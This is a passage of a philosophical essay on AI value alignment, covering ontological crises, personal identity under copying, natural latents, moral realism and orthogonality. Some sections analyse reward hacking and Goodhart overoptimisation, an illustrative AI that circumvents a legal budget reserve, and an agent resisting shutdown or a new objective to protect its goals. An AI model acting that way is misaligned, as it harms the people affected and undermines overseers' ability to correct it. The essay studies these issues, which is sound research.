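In the best of ten runs, the procedure matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, the second cell to the old second cell, and the fourth to the old third. It split the middle cell about equally between the old second and third cells. As one would hope, the right end is still worth 1 and every other cell 0. If the old cells had been worth 0, 2, 6 and 10, the new ones would be worth 0, 2, 4, 6 and 10.

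If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four cells, the new fourth cell would be worth 1 and the new third cell only about 0.5, so the agent would go to the fourth. That is right if its designers chose the old third cell for being next to the right end, but wrong if they chose it for being two steps from the left end. The third cell fit both descriptions in the old model, and the utility function didn't specify which one mattered.

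The procedure can also produce an exact tie. Suppose a robot believes there are two rooms, A and B, and can stay where it is or go through the door between them. It expects to feel a draught 10% of the time in either room. It values being in A at 1 and being in B at 0. It then adopts a more accurate model, in which it feels a draught 15% of the time in one room and 5% of the time in the other.

The robot can match the draughty room to A and the quiet one to B, or the other way round. The two mappings fit equally well, because the door works identically under both and both predict 10% for rooms where the true figures are 15% and 5%. But the draughty room is worth 1 under one mapping and 0 under the other. Averaging the two would make both rooms worth 0.5, and the robot would have no preference between them.

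Ties like this arise because de Blanc requires the mapping to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how anyone labels their states. Whenever the old model has a symmetry that the values lack, every best mapping has an equally good alternative. The robot could break this tie using its own history, for instance if its designers switched it on in A and it has counted its trips through the door. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. His search also found several different mappings that no small adjustment could improve.

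### Persons who can be copied

Wei Dai (2012) applied the idea to people in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*. He imagines a robot that collects loose change around a house and whose model of the world contains coins, furniture and pets. A prankster replaces this model with particle physics. The robot's utility function takes a list of everyday objects as input, so when it receives particles instead, the robot crashes.

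People have long known that their bodies consist of particles, and they still function. Dai's explanation is that we never translated our values into the terms of physics. In everyday thinking we still divide the world into ourselves, other people and mere matter, and we treat someone's pain as a label attached to that person. We use physics only where it helps us predict something. He thinks this approach is rather clever, but doubts that it will work in a future where people have many copies of themselves or merge into group minds.

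The LessWrong wiki's entry *Ontological crisis* gives loss of faith in God as a clear human case. Dai replies that this is at most a mild one, since a world of gods, people and matter differs little from the same world without gods. But even a small change in a believer's picture of the world can take away what she values. If her only terminal value was to do God's will, she would have nothing left to aim at.

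Personal identity is a harder case, because the thing people value seems neither quite there nor quite absent. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a person's existence consists only in the existence of a brain and body and a connected series of thoughts and experiences. In one of his cases, surgeons put each half of a man's brain into a different body, and both patients wake up with his memories and character. They are two people, so they can't both be him, and neither has a better claim to be him. In another, scientists replace a man's cells a few at a time until he has become a copy of Greta Garbo. It is hard to believe that replacing some particular handful of cells would kill him.

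Suppose an AI's fixed goal is for as many living people as possible to survive, and a disaster is about to kill 1,000 people on a remote island. The AI can evacuate 600 of them by boat, or it can scan all 1,000, which destroys the originals, and build replicas elsewhere. The table shows how many people survive under three interpretations of "survive".

| What the AI does | The same brain lives on | Memories and character live on | They live on in exactly one successor |
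|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuates 600 by boat | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Builds one replica of each person | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Builds two replicas of each person | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

The AI might learn everything about brains, memories and scanners without learning which of the three readings to use. The readings agreed about every death and every rescue until somebody built a scanner, so nobody could tell from the AI's record or its designers' instructions which one it had been following.

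Philosophers who know the same facts choose differently. The last column oddly implies that making a second replica is as bad as letting everyone die. Parfit concluded that we should care about the continuity of memory and character rather than about being the same person. Bernard Williams appealed to the opposite intuition, that someone who expects to be tortured tomorrow would still fear it after hearing that he will lose his memories first.

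The old value also leaves other cases unsettled. If the AI deletes one of two replicas an hour after making them, it may have killed a person or only erased an hour of someone's memories. If two people merge into one mind, the AI could count no deaths, one or two. Even the middle column's last entry might be 2,000, which would give the AI a reason to keep making replicas of the same islanders forever.

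Copying also affects a machine whose indirect goal is to do what people want. A commenter on Dai's post asks how someone who wants everyone's views to count equally should treat a person who makes a huge number of copies of himself. Suppose a town supports a new park by 600 votes to 400, and one opponent makes 300 copies of himself. If each copy counts, the opponents win by 700 to 600.

The machine may also have to answer the question about itself. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, points out that whether an agent resists being switched off depends partly on whether the thing being switched off is what has the goals. Some goals are indexical, which means the agent counts them as achieved only if it achieves them itself. An AI that wants to finish a task itself could accept the loss of one copy if it counted every running copy as itself, but would have a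 reason to resist if it counted only that copy. Omohundro's argument that an AI will protect its goals therefore leads to different predictions depending on how the AI draws its own boundaries.

### Rescuing the old value

The Arbital article *Rescuing the utility function* recommends that when we learn that something we value consists of something else, we should by default value that other thing in the same way. For example, people who value warmth for its own sake might learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could conclude that the moving particles *are* heat, that hot water still has it, and that a warm summer is still better than a cold winter, rather than despair because the world contains no real heat. One way to find the right counterpart to an old value is to ask what someone who had always known the truth would have grown up valuing.

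This works well for heat, because one thing in the new picture does nearly everything that heat did in the old one. It helps less when several things could replace the old concept. Arbital mentions people who had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers and of fireplaces as a single thing. *Ontology identification* gives another case, a machine that wants as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. The machine then discovers that atoms have nuclei, and that some carbon atoms have two more neutrons than others. If one factory can make 100 tonnes of diamond from ordinary carbon and another can make 120 tonnes from the heavier carbon-14, the machine's choice depends on whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Its old model can't settle this, because it had no neutrons in it.

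*Ontology identification* compares choosing a counterpart for an old concept in an updated model with deciding whether a chimpanzee is a person once we know that minds have parts and that chimpanzees have some of them. It argues that redefining "person" in terms of those parts settles how much chimpanzees matter. Choosing a counterpart is therefore a value judgment, though it looks like a technical step. Some human disputes rest on concepts that already contain a hidden moral judgment, but "carbon" contained none before a counterpart was chosen.

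Arbital accepts most of this. It presents rescue as a recommendation, not a fact, and admits that a person who stopped caring about warmth would be just as consistent as one who came to value moving particles, so consistency can't decide between them. Dai goes further and suggests that there may be no principled translation for human values, since evolution put our everyday picture of the world together haphazardly, not so that it could be translated.

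When a value is stated in terms of a false theory, translating it into the terms of a better theory is sometimes a mistake. People once thought heat was a fluid called caloric, and someone might have come to value caloric itself. The nearest thing to it in modern physics might be electricity, but someone who had wanted warmth should not start collecting electricity. Arbital suggests returning to the feeling about warmth that came before the false theory and attaching it to the new account of heat. This resembles Hume's man, who stops longing for the fruit once he knows how it tastes. But an agent whose designers wrote "maximise caloric" into it has no earlier feeling to return to.

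Going back can also lose something good. Arbital notes that Christian theology historically helped produce opposition to slavery, through beliefs such as the equality of all souls as God created them. An agent that drops every principle it reached through a belief it now rejects might drop its opposition to slavery too. Correcting a factual error would then make the agent's morals worse by almost anyone's standards.

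Omohundro's argument doesn't determine which counterpart the agent should choose. His chess robot keeps its goal because it scores every future by its present utility function. In an ontological crisis, the agent's present utility function gives no score to the futures its new model describes, so the agent can't use that function to compare translations.

### Values about hidden causes

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* is about what values refer to. Suppose an AI tries to learn what a woman wants by showing her pictures of possible worlds and asking her to rank them. She may not notice that a genocide is taking place in one of them. If a picture shows mass graves, she ranks that world low, but the AI may learn only that she prefers genocides to go unreported. She cares about what is happening, not about her evidence of it, so the AI has to aim at the hidden causes of what she sees.

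Wentworth calls those causes latent variables, meaning things that a model infers to explain observations. People and trees are latent variables, as are ghosts for anyone who believes in them. If the woman wants ghosts to be happy, and not merely to seem happy to her, an AI that knows there are no ghosts can find nothing in the world that her wish refers to. If the AI used her model of the world, its predictions would be worse, but some of the things she values may not exist in its own model. Many of her concepts, such as trees, are less vulnerable to this problem because they match patterns that even an alien with a very different view of the world could recognise.

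In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove when this kind of translation is guaranteed. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world. Each uses a latent variable such that, once you know its value, learning about one part tells you nothing more about the other. Alice is guaranteed to be able to work out her variable from Bob's, whichever variable he uses, if and only if each part alone is enough to determine hers.

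Temperature roughly meets the condition. In a container of gas that has settled down, you can estimate it from a sample taken at either end, and once you know it, knowing the details of one sample barely helps you predict the other. Any variable Bob uses to explain the connection between the samples must include whatever can be read off either one, so it must include temperature, even if he has never heard of heat. The theorem holds approximately when its conditions do.

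Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation reaches a similar result by a different argument. *Condensation* illustrates the theory with an information desk whose clerks must fetch every notebook relevant to a visitor's questions. The clerks want to fetch as little text as possible, so it helps to put material that several answers share, such as differential equations, in a separate notebook. Eisenstat proved that two people who organise the same data in this way, each nearly as well as possible, will end up with nearly matching concepts. *Research directions in condensation* cites further work from 2026, so the theory is still developing.

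These results make it less likely that a superintelligence would lose track of trees or temperature, but they do not determine which translatable concept a value was about. Wentworth and Lorell say that a variable meeting their conditions does not always exist. When it does, it is essentially the only one for those two parts of the world, but it may combine things that people could value separately. For example, a thorough examination of a woman on either Monday or Tuesday would reveal both which brain she has and what she remembers of her childhood, so a variable that explains everything the two days share has to contain both. A superintelligence could probably translate that variable into its own terms perfectly, but the table of islanders would still have more than one column, because the translation would not settle whether a value was about her brain or her memories.

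### Whether such values are frozen

An agent can keep its values literally unchanged by holding on to its old picture of the world. *Ontology identification* gives the example of a diamond maximiser that can consider only universes built from the indivisible atoms of old-fashioned physics. When it sees evidence of nuclear physics, the simplest explanation available to it is that a gigantic computer, built from indivisible atoms, is simulating nuclear physics and feeding the results to its camera. It will then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe that contains the computer. We can't predict what it would do to our universe, even though its goal has not changed.

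De Blanc suggests that, before switching an agent on, programmers could write its utility function for one model they understand and use a rule to translate it into every other model the agent might adopt. The agent's values would then be completely fixed, because nothing it learned could change the utility function or the rule. But the rule would determine whether the agent counts the scanner as killing people, and the programmers might have chosen the rule without considering scanners.

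Without such a rule, an agent's values are fixed only for the cases its old picture of the world covered. Its first decision about the islanders will add something to those values that did not come from the facts. If that decision is wrong, the agent makes a value error, even if its designers gave it exactly the value they held and everything it has learned since is correct.

The more an agent learns beyond what its designers knew, the more often it will have to decide how to apply values whose concepts no longer fit the facts. *Ontology identification* expects this problem to arise well before a machine discovers new physics, when it merely finds a more efficient way to represent things it already knows about. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that using AI systems also changes these concepts. Once millions of people write with AI, it says, "honesty" no longer means what it meant when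 the designers encoded it, and retraining on new data can't repair that. This seems overstated, because honesty may mean what it always did while people argue about whether a man deceives a widow by sending her a machine-written letter of condolence. Still, nobody who taught a machine to be honest before such letters existed had told it whether sending one is deceptive.

The machine could ask its programmers whenever it is unsure how to reinterpret its goals. This would probably catch many mistakes, provided the machine notices that there is a choice to make. But as *Ontology identification* observes, "programmer" is a concept from the machine's old picture of the world, so the same problem can arise there too. For example, if someone has made ten copies of a programmer and the copies disagree, the machine will have to decide whose answer counts.

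## Errors in the values themselves, and whether moral truths can be learned

A machine could have no false beliefs about the world and solve every puzzle about copies and scanners as its designers would have wanted, yet still make value errors, whether those errors are judged by a set of correct values or by the assessor's own.

### Errors that full information leaves in place

An agent's values can leave out some beings altogether. The cook who cared only about human suffering left out crabs, and an AI could leave out digital minds on a far larger scale. In *Better Futures*, essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) suggests that digital minds may one day greatly outnumber biological beings, and that people may own them as they now own software. An AI that valued only human welfare would do nothing for digital workers, even if scientists proved that they suffered.

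Protest may not help digital workers either. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill note that moral progress has often come from mistreated groups speaking up for themselves, but designers could build workers that never complain.

An agent can also care about everything that matters but weigh it wrongly. Allowing for his uncertainty between moral views, MacAskill tentatively estimates that suffering should count about four to ten times as much as happiness. In a future with six units of happiness for every unit of suffering, the balance is +2 if suffering counts four times as much, so the future is worth having. If suffering counts ten times as much, the balance is −4 and an empty universe would be better. Two agents at opposite ends of this range could agree exactly about how everyone feels and still disagree about whether to create this future.

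Agents can also differ in their attitudes to risk. Suppose an epidemic threatens 1,000 people. An old vaccine will certainly save 400 of them, while a new one has a 50% chance of saving 900 and otherwise saves nobody. An agent that wants to save as many people as possible on average chooses the new vaccine, which saves 450 on average. A more cautious agent chooses the old one, even though it accepts the same probabilities. If many such choices came up and their outcomes were independent, always choosing the new vaccine would almost certainly save more people overall, and the cautious agent might then choose it too. But this reasoning doesn't apply to a civilisation that stakes everything on one technology, because it can't repeat the gamble.

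Standard expected utility theory can explain the agent's caution only if the agent values the 900th survivor less than the first, which is an odd way to value lives. Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that a rational agent may instead give extra weight to the worse possibilities. If she is right, neither the facts nor the rules of rational choice determine how cautious to be.

The last of these errors concerns the creation of new lives. Suppose a machine can bring about a future with 10 billion people, each with a lifetime wellbeing of 80, or one with 100 billion people at 10 each. On the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, the larger population is better, by 1,000 billion to 800 billion. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only to the extent that its wellbeing exceeds some positive level, and a life below that level reduces the total. With the level at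 5, the smaller population is better, by 750 billion to 500 billion.

On that view, a happy digital being that lives for an hour and has a lifetime wellbeing of 1 makes the world worse by 4, so a machine that creates a billion of them does great harm. On the total view, the machine does some good. Philosophers can't easily settle the question because, as *How hard to achieve is eutopia* mentions, impossibility theorems show that no theory of population can satisfy all of a list of principles that each seem obvious.

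### Two utilitarians who want different worlds

Moorhouse and MacAskill call open questions of this sort "free parameters" in ethics. Their main example is two people who, after reflection, are both classical utilitarians, meaning they want the greatest possible surplus of happiness over suffering. They agree on most of what moral philosophers argue about, including how to value new lives. But to build the best world, they must also agree on which brains or other physical structures produce happiness most efficiently. Even if both think that any system carrying out the right computations can be happy, they must still agree on which experiences are best, including experiences nobody has had.

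Suppose Ann thinks the best experience is a kind of ecstatic love and Ben thinks it is a kind of serene understanding. Each rates the other's favourite at a hundredth of their own for the same computing power. If Ann controls all the computers, she uses them to produce ecstatic love, and by Ben's standard the world has 1% of the value it could have had. If they divide the computers equally, each gets about half of the possible value by their own standard. But with a thousand such people and an equal division, each gets only about 1%. Dividing things up works well when people want different resources, but not when everyone wants to use all the computers for something different.

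The figure of a hundredth is invented, but Moorhouse and MacAskill expect big gaps because they think the best experiences are far better than nearly all others, as a few cities are far larger than most towns. MacAskill's series quotes Dostoevsky, who said that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy. Ten years is about 315 million seconds, so if five seconds of bliss were worth that much, each would be about 60 million times better than a second of ordinary life. MacAskill doubts that Dostoevsky would have made the trade. He cites a survey in which more than half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

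A classical utilitarian might object that Ann and Ben disagree about a fact. If happiness is a feeling with a definite strength, one of them is wrong about its strength, and better brain science would settle which. This would work if different ways of measuring happiness agreed. But a person could report that ecstasy is ten times as intense as serenity, give up at most three hours of serenity for an hour of ecstasy, and want to repeat the serenity more often. Brain science could explain all three findings without showing which one measures how good the experience is.

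For their argument, Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that there are no moral truths independent of what people would endorse. Nothing in the experiences themselves then makes one better than another, and they think shared human preferences are far too weak a guide for two people to pick the same one from such a vast range. Reflection can't settle the choice either, because each person must decide how much weight to give her first intuitions against a theory's simplicity, and how far from her starting point she is willing to go.

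### Whether only a narrow range of futures is very good

If small differences in values lead to worlds of very different worth, an agent with nearly the right values will lose most of the possible value, whatever it learns. If many futures are about equally good, nearly right values are enough. The first of these is the narrow view, and the argument that Ann and Ben each lose so much depends on it.

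MacAskill and Moorhouse measure the value of a future with gambles. Extinction scores 0, and the best future humanity could realistically reach scores 1. A future is "mostly great" if it scores above 0.5, meaning it is better than a coin toss between those two outcomes. They ask readers to imagine a common-sense utopia of 100 billion free and very happy people, with no war and hardly any suffering. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, they admit that most of us would strongly prefer a guarantee of this utopia to a 10% chance of the best possible future and a 90% chance of extinction, but they think this intuition is mistaken.

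Their simplest model treats the value of the future as a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so a very low score on one makes the whole future nearly worthless. With five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the average future is worth about 0.03. The best realistic future, in the top 0.1%, is worth about 0.48. A future better than three-quarters of the others is worth 0.034, about 7% of the best realistic one.

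The result comes largely from multiplying the five factors. If value were their average instead, the best realistic future would be worth about 0.87 and a typical one 0.5, or 58% of the best, which is mostly great. The result also depends on the factors being independent. A society that gets one moral question right by thinking carefully will probably do better on the others, and if all five factors always rose and fell together, the product would average a sixth instead of a thirty-second. Some goods do seem to multiply, since money or friends can hardly redeem a life of constant pain. But a world of happy and free people who are all rather alike seems to have lost only some of its value.

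MacAskill's other argument compares moral views by how they treat scale. Under total utilitarianism, twice the resources can bring twice the value. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on that view an ideal society that stayed in the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value.

Even on views where value has a ceiling, a small flaw can matter a great deal. Suppose one utopian star system gets us halfway to the ceiling. If we score good and bad things separately and treat them alike, one star system of misery subtracts as much as one utopian system adds on its own. A civilisation with 10²² flourishing stars and a single miserable one would then get only about halfway, no better than one utopian system.

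MacAskill allows one exception, a view that subtracts the bad from the good and then applies the ceiling to the difference that humanity makes. On this view, a great future is easy to reach. He rejects it partly because it implies that, where good and bad cancel out across millions of galaxies, adding one utopian system would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one. That implication is strange, but so is the one about the single miserable star, and it isn't clear why the first should be harder to accept than the second.

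The method also assumes that any two futures are comparable, which MacAskill calls a very substantive assumption. Someone who thinks that neither a world of deep friendships nor a world of great art is better, and that they aren't equally good, can't say what fraction of the best future's value either one has.

The narrow view is plausible for people who care about total happiness across the universe, and much less so for others. It is also easy to misread. According to a reply in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value shouldn't be thought of as barren, because it could be wonderful for everyone in it.

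### An objective that leaves something out

Learning can also make an agent with faulty values more harmful. The best-known proof is in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. They describe the world as a list of attributes, each with a minimum value, and people want more of every attribute. Resources are limited, so increasing one attribute leaves fewer resources for the others. People give an AI an objective that increases with some of the attributes but leaves out at least one. The AI then changes the world step by step to raise its score on that objective.

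Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles, every attribute omitted from the AI's objective ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the AI could reduce it a little and spend the freed resources on an attribute in its objective. That would raise its score, so the process would not yet have settled.

They also show that the loss to people has no limit when, roughly, reducing any single attribute towards its minimum makes people worse off without end, however much they have of everything else.

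Suppose a town has 100 million pounds a year to spend on hospitals, schools and clean rivers, and the value to residents is the product of the three amounts. An AI manages the budget, but its objective multiplies only the amounts for hospitals and schools. The law reserves 70 million for rivers, and at first the AI divides the rest equally between the other two. Then it gradually learns enough about the law to find ways round it.

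| River money the AI has learned to redirect (millions) | Hospitals | Schools | Rivers | AI's score | Value to residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 15 | 70 | 225 | 15,750 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 900 | 36,000 |
| 50 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 1,600 | 32,000 |
| 70 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 2,500 | 0 |

The AI's first discoveries more than double the value to residents, because the town was spending too much on rivers. Its later discoveries destroy all of that value. Throughout, the AI may know precisely how much people miss the rivers. Someone who had watched only its early work would have had good reason to trust it.

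Even if the AI gives the rivers a small weight, learning all the facts can leave residents worse off than if it had learned nothing. If rivers count a tenth as much as hospitals or schools in its objective, because it raises river spending to the power of 0.1 before multiplying, a fully informed AI spends about 4.8 million on them. The value to residents is then about 10,800.

Under the theorem, the residents need not suffer much. If they would accept a pound spent on schools in place of a pound spent on rivers, they lose nothing when the rivers get no money. How much they lose depends on whether the values of the different goods multiply or add, as in the argument about narrow futures.

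The assumption about resources can fail too. If dirty rivers make people ill, an AI that wants good health will keep them fairly clean, at least until it finds a way to prevent the illness that uses fewer resources. A real AI may also stop long before it reaches the limit.

Joar Skalse and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), call a substitute objective unhackable if raising it can never lower the true one. They prove that when an agent can choose any way of behaving, including ones that involve chance, no substitute is unhackable unless it ranks behaviour exactly as the true objective does or one of the two objectives is constant. Simplifying the true objective by leaving out a few terms is therefore not safe. But when the agent has only a limited set of behaviours to choose from, useful unhackable objectives do exist.

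In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one large language model as a stand-in for human judgment and trained smaller models to imitate its scores. When they optimised text to raise a smaller model's score, the large model's score rose at first and then fell, much like the value to residents of the town. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Jacek Karwowski and colleagues found the same rise and fall in many simulated environments, though not all. They proved that an agent can avoid the fall by stopping early enough, provided its designers know roughly how far the objective may be from the true one.

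Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest holding any attributes the objective omits at their current levels, or letting people update the objective over time. In the town, residents who noticed the state of the rivers after the second discovery could add them to the list. But updating works only if the AI accepts a new objective, and an agent that protects its goals has a reason to resist one.

### Moral truths as natural facts

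All of this assumes that the agent's goal lists particular things, such as hospitals and schools. The best reply to the pessimists is to give the agent a different goal. If there are moral truths and the agent's fixed goal is to do what is right, it can learn that rivers or digital workers matter in the same way it learns anything else. Every error it makes about the value of particular things is then a mistake about what is right, which learning can correct.

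Learning moral truths is easiest to picture if they are natural facts. Richard Boyd argued in *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988) that goodness is a cluster of things that satisfy important human needs, including health, friendship, cooperation and control over one's own life. They belong together because each tends to support the others. For example, people with friends stay healthier, and healthy people find it easier to work together.

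Boyd thought that "good" refers to this cluster much as "water" refers to H₂O. People talked about water for thousands of years without knowing its chemistry, but they were still talking about H₂O, because H₂O caused them to use the word as they did. So people can be badly wrong about what is good and still be talking about it.

Peter Railton's account is similar. He starts with what is good for individuals, as in the case of Lonnie and the milk, and takes moral rightness to be what would be rational from a social point of view that counts everyone's interests equally. He adds that societies get some feedback, since those that ignore a group's interests tend to suffer unrest.

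Suppose engineers in 1800 build a superintelligence and tell it to do what is good, and most of them think slavery is acceptable. If "good" means whatever they associate with the word, the machine permits slavery. If Boyd is right, the machine investigates what the word has always referred to, which is a cluster of human goods. It finds that slavery wrecks nearly everything in that cluster, and it opposes its makers. This is compatible with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which concerns the goals an intelligent agent can have, not what it can believe its goal refers to.

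In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised a well-known objection called Moral Twin Earth. They imagine a planet like ours where the word "good" is connected to a different property. For example, our use of it might track overall human flourishing, while the inhabitants' use tracks obedience to certain strict duties. If "good" worked like "water", we and the inhabitants would be talking about different things, as we would be if their "water" were some other liquid. But when the inhabitants say it is good to let five people die rather than break a promise, we think they disagree with us. If they do, investigating what causes people to use the word cannot settle who is right.

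The parts of Boyd's cluster belong together because, in human life so far, they support one another. A superintelligence might be able to produce some parts without the others, such as health without friendship, or contentment without control over one's life. It would then have to decide how much each part mattered, which raises the question of weights again. Boyd's account seems strongest for wrongs such as slavery, which damage almost every part of the cluster at once.

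### Reaching moral truths by reasoning

Derek Parfit believed in moral truths but denied that they are natural facts. In *On What Matters* (2011) he compares them to truths of mathematics or logic, which we discover by thinking. His convergence claim is that people would have sufficiently similar moral beliefs if they knew all the relevant non-moral facts, used the same concepts, had reflected carefully on the arguments and were free from distorting influences. Knowing the facts is only one of these conditions. Parfit thought that if people in ideal conditions would still disagree deeply, it would be hard to believe that anyone can recognise moral truths.

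Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* argues that the best versions of three rival moral traditions lead to the same principles. The traditions are Kant's ethics, T. M. Scanlon's contractualism (on which an act is wrong if it breaks rules nobody could reasonably reject) and rule consequentialism (on which the right rules are those whose general acceptance would make things go best). Parfit wrote that philosophers in these traditions have been climbing the same mountain on different sides. Susan Wolf, in a commentary printed with the book, doubted that there was a single mountain. Even if Parfit is right, three theories that forbid the same acts may still disagree about which experiences are best or how large the population should ideally be.

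A case from Parfit's earlier *Reasons and Persons* shows how reason might correct a value. A man cares about his future pains as anyone would, unless they will come on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. He knows that the agony will hurt just as much and that he will be the one to feel it, and he has no unusual beliefs about time. Hume would have to say that the man makes no mistake. Parfit thinks the preference is plainly irrational, because a pain is no less worth caring about when it comes on a Tuesday.

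A superintelligence could help test the convergence claim. According to Moorhouse and MacAskill, people with advanced AI could run billions of simulated reflections, from different starting points and by different methods. If nearly all of them reached the same view, that would be impressive evidence, unless they had inherited the same bias from whoever set them up. If many disagreed, Parfit could still say that some distorting influence had affected them. His claim needs an account of distortion that doesn't treat disagreement itself as a sign of it.

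### Wanting what is right, whatever it is

Whether an agent would act on a moral truth it discovered depends on how its values refer to what is right. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Alice wants to do what is best, which could mean two things. She may want to help the poor and believe that this is best, but she would carry on helping them if she learned that something else was better. Philosophers call this motivation *de re*, meaning "of the thing". Or she may want to do whatever is best, and help the poor because she believes that this is best, so she would change course if she learned otherwise. This is motivation *de dicto*, "of what is said", because she wants to satisfy the description "what is best".

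An agent whose values are all de re can know the moral truth and ignore it. Suppose Alice has only de re values, and a proof convinces her that preventing insect suffering is a hundred times more important than anything she does for the poor. Her work doesn't change, because none of her desires depend on what is morally right.

An agent with the de dicto goal treats a moral question like a factual question about a well. Suppose it is 60% sure that insects' pain matters morally. It can spend a fund on insects, which is worth 10 if their pain matters and nothing if it doesn't, or on a library, which is worth 5 either way. Spending on insects is worth 6 on average, so the agent chooses that. If it could learn the truth first, it would expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8. The answer is therefore worth 2 to it, which gives it a reason to study ethics. The same answer would be worth nothing to an agent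 that simply wants libraries.

But the official could have the water tested in a laboratory, whereas there is no agreed test of whether insects' pain matters, and no agreed way to compare the importance of insects under one moral theory with that of libraries under another.

Many people also think something is wrong with a person who is moved only by the thought of doing right. Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that good people care directly about honesty and about the welfare of their families and friends, and that caring only about doing what is right makes a fetish of morality. For a machine, this is partly a question of safety. If it came to believe a terrible moral theory, a de dicto goal of doing what is right would make it act on that theory wholeheartedly, whereas a direct concern for people might hold it back. A machine with both would correct its errors more slowly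 but be harder to mislead. If there are no moral truths, a machine with only the de dicto goal has no goal it could achieve.

### Whether moral belief must motivate

Some philosophers think that de re agents like Alice can't exist as described. Moral internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is thereby motivated, at least to some degree, to do it. Externalists think a person can make the judgment without being motivated at all. Olle Häggström has pointed out that if internalism is true, and objective moral truths exist and can be known, a superintelligence would know them and be motivated to act on them. It would therefore have to be moral, whatever goal it started with.

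Both premises, moral realism and internalism, have substantial support among metaethicists. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of them accepted or leaned towards moral realism, 41% towards internalism and 45% towards externalism. If views on realism and internalism were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true share is probably smaller.

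Dung replies that internalism is a claim about which states count as moral judgments, so it predicts nothing about how a clever machine will behave. He illustrates this with amoralists, people who understand morality very well in theory but feel no motivation to follow it. A professor of ethics could be one. Internalists usually accept that such people exist, but say that an amoralist who calls stealing wrong isn't sincerely judging it to be wrong. Perhaps she means only that other people call it wrong. Likewise, if a superintelligence announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalists would say that it had never made a sincere moral judgment, but this would not make it any less dangerous.

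Many internalists claim only that moral judgment motivates agents who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. Others allow that opposing motives can outweigh the moral one.

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe another problem that remains even if internalism is true in its strong form. People who expect a moral truth to make them act against their own interests may prefer not to learn it, as some of us avoid hearing about our duty to give to charity. A paperclip maximiser would have the same reason to avoid learning about ethics if it expected a sincere moral judgment to lead it to make fewer paperclips. It might instead learn to predict what moral philosophers say, which would be enough for dealing with them.

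Dung's reply succeeds against Häggström's argument. It is weaker against someone like Parfit, because Dung's defence of the orthogonality thesis depends, as he acknowledges, on the claim that something can motivate a superintelligence only if it serves a goal the machine already has. This is Hume's view of motivation. Parfit could answer that a rational agent who sees a decisive reason to do something can come to want to do it, even if it serves no desire the agent already had. But Parfit's view is about rational agents, and a very capable machine may not be rational in his sense.

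### Michael Smith on criticising basic desires

Parfit's man who ignores Tuesdays seems to have an irrational desire, but it is hard to say in general what makes a basic desire open to criticism. In his 1994 book, Smith argued that reason can criticise a basic desire that conflicts with what all possible ideal reasoners would want. He expected such reasoners to agree because, as their arguments improved, their beliefs about what is desirable would converge and their desires would follow. *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (Smith 2024) explains why he now thinks this answer was wrong.

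He now gives the case of two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names are thinly disguised versions of Peter Singer's and Scanlon's. Each studies the other's premises, finds satisfactory grounds for rejecting them and makes all his own views consistent. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist. If ideal reasoners agree, at least one of the two isn't an ideal reasoner, but nobody can say which without first knowing what is really desirable. The argument is circular, because the agreement of ideal reasoners was supposed to establish what is desirable.

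Smith's new argument starts from what an agent is. Some kinds of thing come with a standard for being a good example of the kind. A good parasite, for instance, succeeds in feeding on its host. Smith thinks "agent" is a kind like this. Agents are beings that act on desires and on beliefs about how to satisfy them. The best agent does what it has most reason to do, and would still do so if circumstances were somewhat different.

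An ideal agent, as Hume might describe it, knows how to achieve its ends and has desires that fit together. Smith adds enough self-control to act on its reasons when tempted not to. Its success is still fragile. What it wants on Monday may require it to destroy what it will want on Friday. Other agents may also get in its way, unless their desires happen to fit its own, it can dominate them, or they are too far away to matter.

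Smith then describes an agent with two further basic desires: that all agents have the knowledge and abilities they need to satisfy their desires, and that it not interfere with anyone who is using them. In his ideal world everybody has these desires, so nobody wrecks their own future or anyone else's. If one of these agents lost the desire not to interfere, it would recognise this as a fault and use its self-control to leave the others alone. Smith thinks this is the better account of an ideal agent because such agents do what they have reason to do more robustly. It follows that any possible reflective agent that lacks these desires is open to criticism, whatever else it wants.

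If this is right, a paperclip maximiser has made a mistake even when all its other beliefs are true and its desires fit together perfectly. But Smith defers the argument that no rival account of an ideal agent is better than his. A superintelligence might also be robust if it were so powerful that nobody could interfere with it in any situation remotely like its actual one. Smith would have to show that help and restraint make an agent more robust than overwhelming power does.

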